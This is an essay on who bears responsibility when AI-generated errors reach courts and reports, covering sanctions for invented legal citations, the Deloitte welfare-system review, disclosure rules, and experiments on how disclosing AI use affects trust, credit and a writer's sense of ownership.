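After *Mata*, some judges wanted to know in advance whether a filing contained AI-generated text. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, was one of the first to require lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule for all filings, including those from people without lawyers.

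Many of the 13 comments on the court's proposal argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court eventually dropped the proposal and reminded lawyers to check their work. In December 2025, an advisory committee of the Ninth Circuit also noted that the rules do not directly regulate how anyone prepares a filing. It said that by signing, the signer attests to having reviewed the filing and to being responsible for its accuracy.

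Other courts have put the duty to verify into their rules. The federal court for eastern Texas tells lawyers who use generative AI to verify the content it generates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state rule that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording also covers errors made by a human researcher.

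The best argument for advance disclosure is that it shows a busy judge which filings to check, but so many lawyers now use AI that most filings would carry the same notice. Some people may also not realise they have used it. In November a British prosecutor admitted citing a case that did not exist. The Guardian, quoted in the guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. A prosecutor who thought of this as searching the web might honestly have certified that no AI was used, but verifying the citation would still have caught the error.

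In the Ninth Circuit, a lawyer who discovers a hallucination must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the error, and explain how it happened. The lawyers in *Lnu* instead called the invented cases typographical errors and offered real ones with similar names, which didn't support their arguments either. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that AI had been used, then conceded that it was possible. The court suspended both lawyers, mainly for this lack of candour. It also required them to certify their AI use and citation checks in that court for two years, a requirement that courts had rejected for lawyers in general.

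### A government report with invented references

Outside the courts, a client usually has to find the errors itself or rely on an outsider to find them. In 2025 the Australian employment department published a review of the computer system it uses to penalise welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist.

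A corrected version in October removed these references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The new version also disclosed for the first time that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

The department stated that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes gave several real references where the old one had given a single invented one, which suggests that the original claims were not based on any particular source. The lawyers in *Lnu* similarly searched for real cases to replace invented ones. In both episodes, finding a real citation afterwards did not show that anyone had evidence for the claim when they made it.

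### Blame without a chance to check

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection to holding the nearest person responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator may likewise absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over the system. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

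The court cases partly fit this description. All 19 rulings in Vaquill's tracker penalise lawyers or their firms, and none penalises a company that made the AI tool. Employers can also make checking impossible. If a brief cites 30 decisions and reading the relevant part of each takes ten minutes, checking them all takes five hours. A junior lawyer who has only an hour before the deadline must either sign the brief with most of the citations unread or defy a superior. An engineer who has to approve dozens of changes written by AI agents each day is in a similar position.

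The usual reply is that nobody has to sign a document they haven't read, and that a signature is valuable to others because the signer could have refused. This is convincing for most of the lawyers above. LoDuca could have just looked up a few cases. The managing attorney in *Lnu* ran a firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and lawyers normally didn't check the citations. The rule held him responsible for a system he ran himself, and the court did not discipline the graduates.

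The reply is weaker when someone would lose their job for refusing, or when their role is a formality. In *Withers*, the court removed the local lawyers from the case even though they had not drafted the filings. But they could have read them, and a local lawyer who never reads the filings gives the court no protection. The penalties also reflected the lawyers' different conduct, since those who had used AI paid more and lost the right to appear in that district for two years.

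Courts can reduce the unfairness to junior staff by also holding employers responsible. US federal trial courts must normally hold a law firm jointly responsible when its lawyers violate the rule on signing court filings. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Illinois court ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and its lawyer $10,000. By contrast, Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm with a policy on AI, which over 200 of its staff had received training on. The court imposed no penalty on the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he had almost certainly been warned.

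That case suggests that courts give firms some credit for taking care, though a policy alone is weak evidence of it. The firm in *Lnu* said it had banned AI, but nobody checked whether staff obeyed, so the ban had no effect. A better test would be whether the employer gave signers enough time to read what they signed.

People without lawyers are least able to check, because they may not know how to find or interpret a decision. Judges seem to take this into account. A May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database lists 28 decisions about self-represented people from the last nine days of April. None imposed a fine, and 16 gave a warning. Several of the lawyers in the same list had to pay $1,000 or more.

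When a judge or arbitrator signs AI-assisted work, the parties may suffer most of the consequences. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on four invented cases and one invented scholarly work. The annulment corrected the record, but the winning side lost its award.

### What disclosure does to trust

People who disclose that they used AI may lose others' trust even if they checked their work carefully. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants typically read about a person doing a piece of work and then rated how much they trusted that person. Some read that the person had disclosed using AI, while others read no such disclosure or read that a human assistant had helped.

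Disclosing the use of AI consistently lowered trust. Trust fell by about 16% when students read that a professor had used AI in grading, 18% when investors read that a company had used it in advertising, and 20% when clients read that a graphic designer had used it. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people saw using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the job. The drop was smaller, but remained, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

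These experiments mostly used short descriptions of strangers. They don't show how a client would react after years of good work from the same designer, or whether the penalty will last as AI use becomes ordinary.

*Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to find them lazier and less competent than if they had used a conventional tool, and were less willing to tell their manager about using it. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. The penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task, and evaluators who often used AI themselves judged AI users more favourably.

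### Credit and memory

People also give an AI less credit than a person for the same contribution. Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz surveyed 155 knowledge workers for *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025). They described a document that someone had written with a partner, either a person or an AI, and varied what the partner contributed, how much, and on whose initiative. Participants consistently gave the AI less credit for equivalent work, although they considered it important to disclose its involvement.

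Giving a model less credit than a person for the same work is reasonable if credit is a reward, since a model gains nothing from it. But a byline that does this would mislead readers who want to know who produced the words. A human co-writer who drafted 750 words of a 1,000-word article would expect to be named as an author, whereas someone who has a model draft those words may come to regard the article as essentially their own.

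The writing experiment by Zhang and colleagues measured this feeling of ownership directly. Each of 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Reported mental effort fell by about 0.9 points. Each kind of help came with a different writing task, so part of the drop in ownership may come from the tasks. For example, people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email.

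Half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of the other half, yet they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. This comparison is sounder because both groups did the same tasks. Writers can therefore feel more ownership of a text even when they wrote less of it.

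People's memory of what AI contributed is also unreliable. Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked them which ideas and texts had involved AI. As Xiao notes, correct answers declined most when people had mixed their own work with the chatbot's, for example by developing their own idea with its help. The person who wrote the 1,000-word article did this, so a disclosure written from memory a week later could be wrong even if it was honest.

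### Why people keep quiet

These findings imply that people have an incentive to conceal AI use. Someone considering only their own reputation does better to stay silent whenever the trust they would lose if somebody else exposed them, multiplied by the probability of exposure, is less than the trust they would lose by disclosing. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party damages trust more than disclosure does. But if exposure did twice as much damage, staying silent would still be better for that person's reputation as long as the probability of exposure was below one half.

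For ordinary prose, p is often much lower than that. Detectors miss light editing and sometimes flag the work of honest writers, and revision weakens text watermarks. This may help explain why so few journal articles disclose AI use, even where the rules require it.

Invented citations are harder to conceal because anyone can look them up. Judges also punish concealment separately. In *Lnu*, *Fletcher* and *Mata*, they indicated that prompt honesty would probably have led to a lighter outcome. In *Whiting*, two lawyers refused to answer the court's questions about more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, and had to pay $15,000 each plus the other side's fees. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that the court treated the fake citations as misconduct in arguing the appeal. Honesty doesn't remove the penalty altogether. Counsel in *Farris* responded promptly and candidly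 but still lost his pay for the appeal.

It is less clear whether more detailed disclosure would help outside court. Schilke and Reimann tested several wordings of the disclosure, and none removed the penalty. It also made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. However, participants read only brief statements, not a passage-by-passage account of a document or proof that somebody had checked it.

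Readers rated Humanly's writing certificates highly for trust, but no comparison group saw the same texts with an ordinary disclosure, so the ratings don't show whether certificates reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use. Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple experiment, giving people the same article with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a full statement with a log of the checks, and then measuring their trust in its author.

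Until somebody runs it, the more promising approach is to change how disclosure affects writers. An employer can require everyone to make a statement, so that it no longer singles anybody out. Neither this nor a journal's promise not to hold disclosure against authors would remove readers' distrust, but both would protect writers' careers from it.

### Where a better record would have changed the outcome

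A fuller record of AI use would have made little difference to the basic violation in most of the court cases, because the signers had not read what they cited. In *Mata*, Schwartz already knew that the decisions came from ChatGPT. A log might have prompted LoDuca, who did not know this, to look them up, but asking Schwartz about them would have done the same.

A record could have mattered more to the penalty in *Lnu*. If the firm had kept the graduates' prompts, the lawyers could have found out where the invented cases came from before they blamed a typing error. The court wrote that an early admission might have led to lesser sanctions. In *Fletcher*, a record of checking would have been more useful. If the lawyer had opened any of the cases, a dated list of the ones she opened would have answered the judges' main question.

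A record of which passages and references the tool had supplied might have kept the errors in the Australian report from reaching the public. With the record, the department could have checked those references before accepting the work. Deloitte could have checked the whole list without knowing which references came from AI, since it had only 141 entries.

An English assault case described in Bot Mutiny is the clearest argument for keeping a record, because the signer's acceptance of responsibility could not have been enough. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement. Such a statement is supposed to tell the sentencing judge how the crime affected someone, so its value depends on where the words came from. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should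 ever prepare a witness statement this way. If the transcript and prompt had accompanied the statement, the sentencing judge could have relied on what the mother said and ignored what Copilot added.
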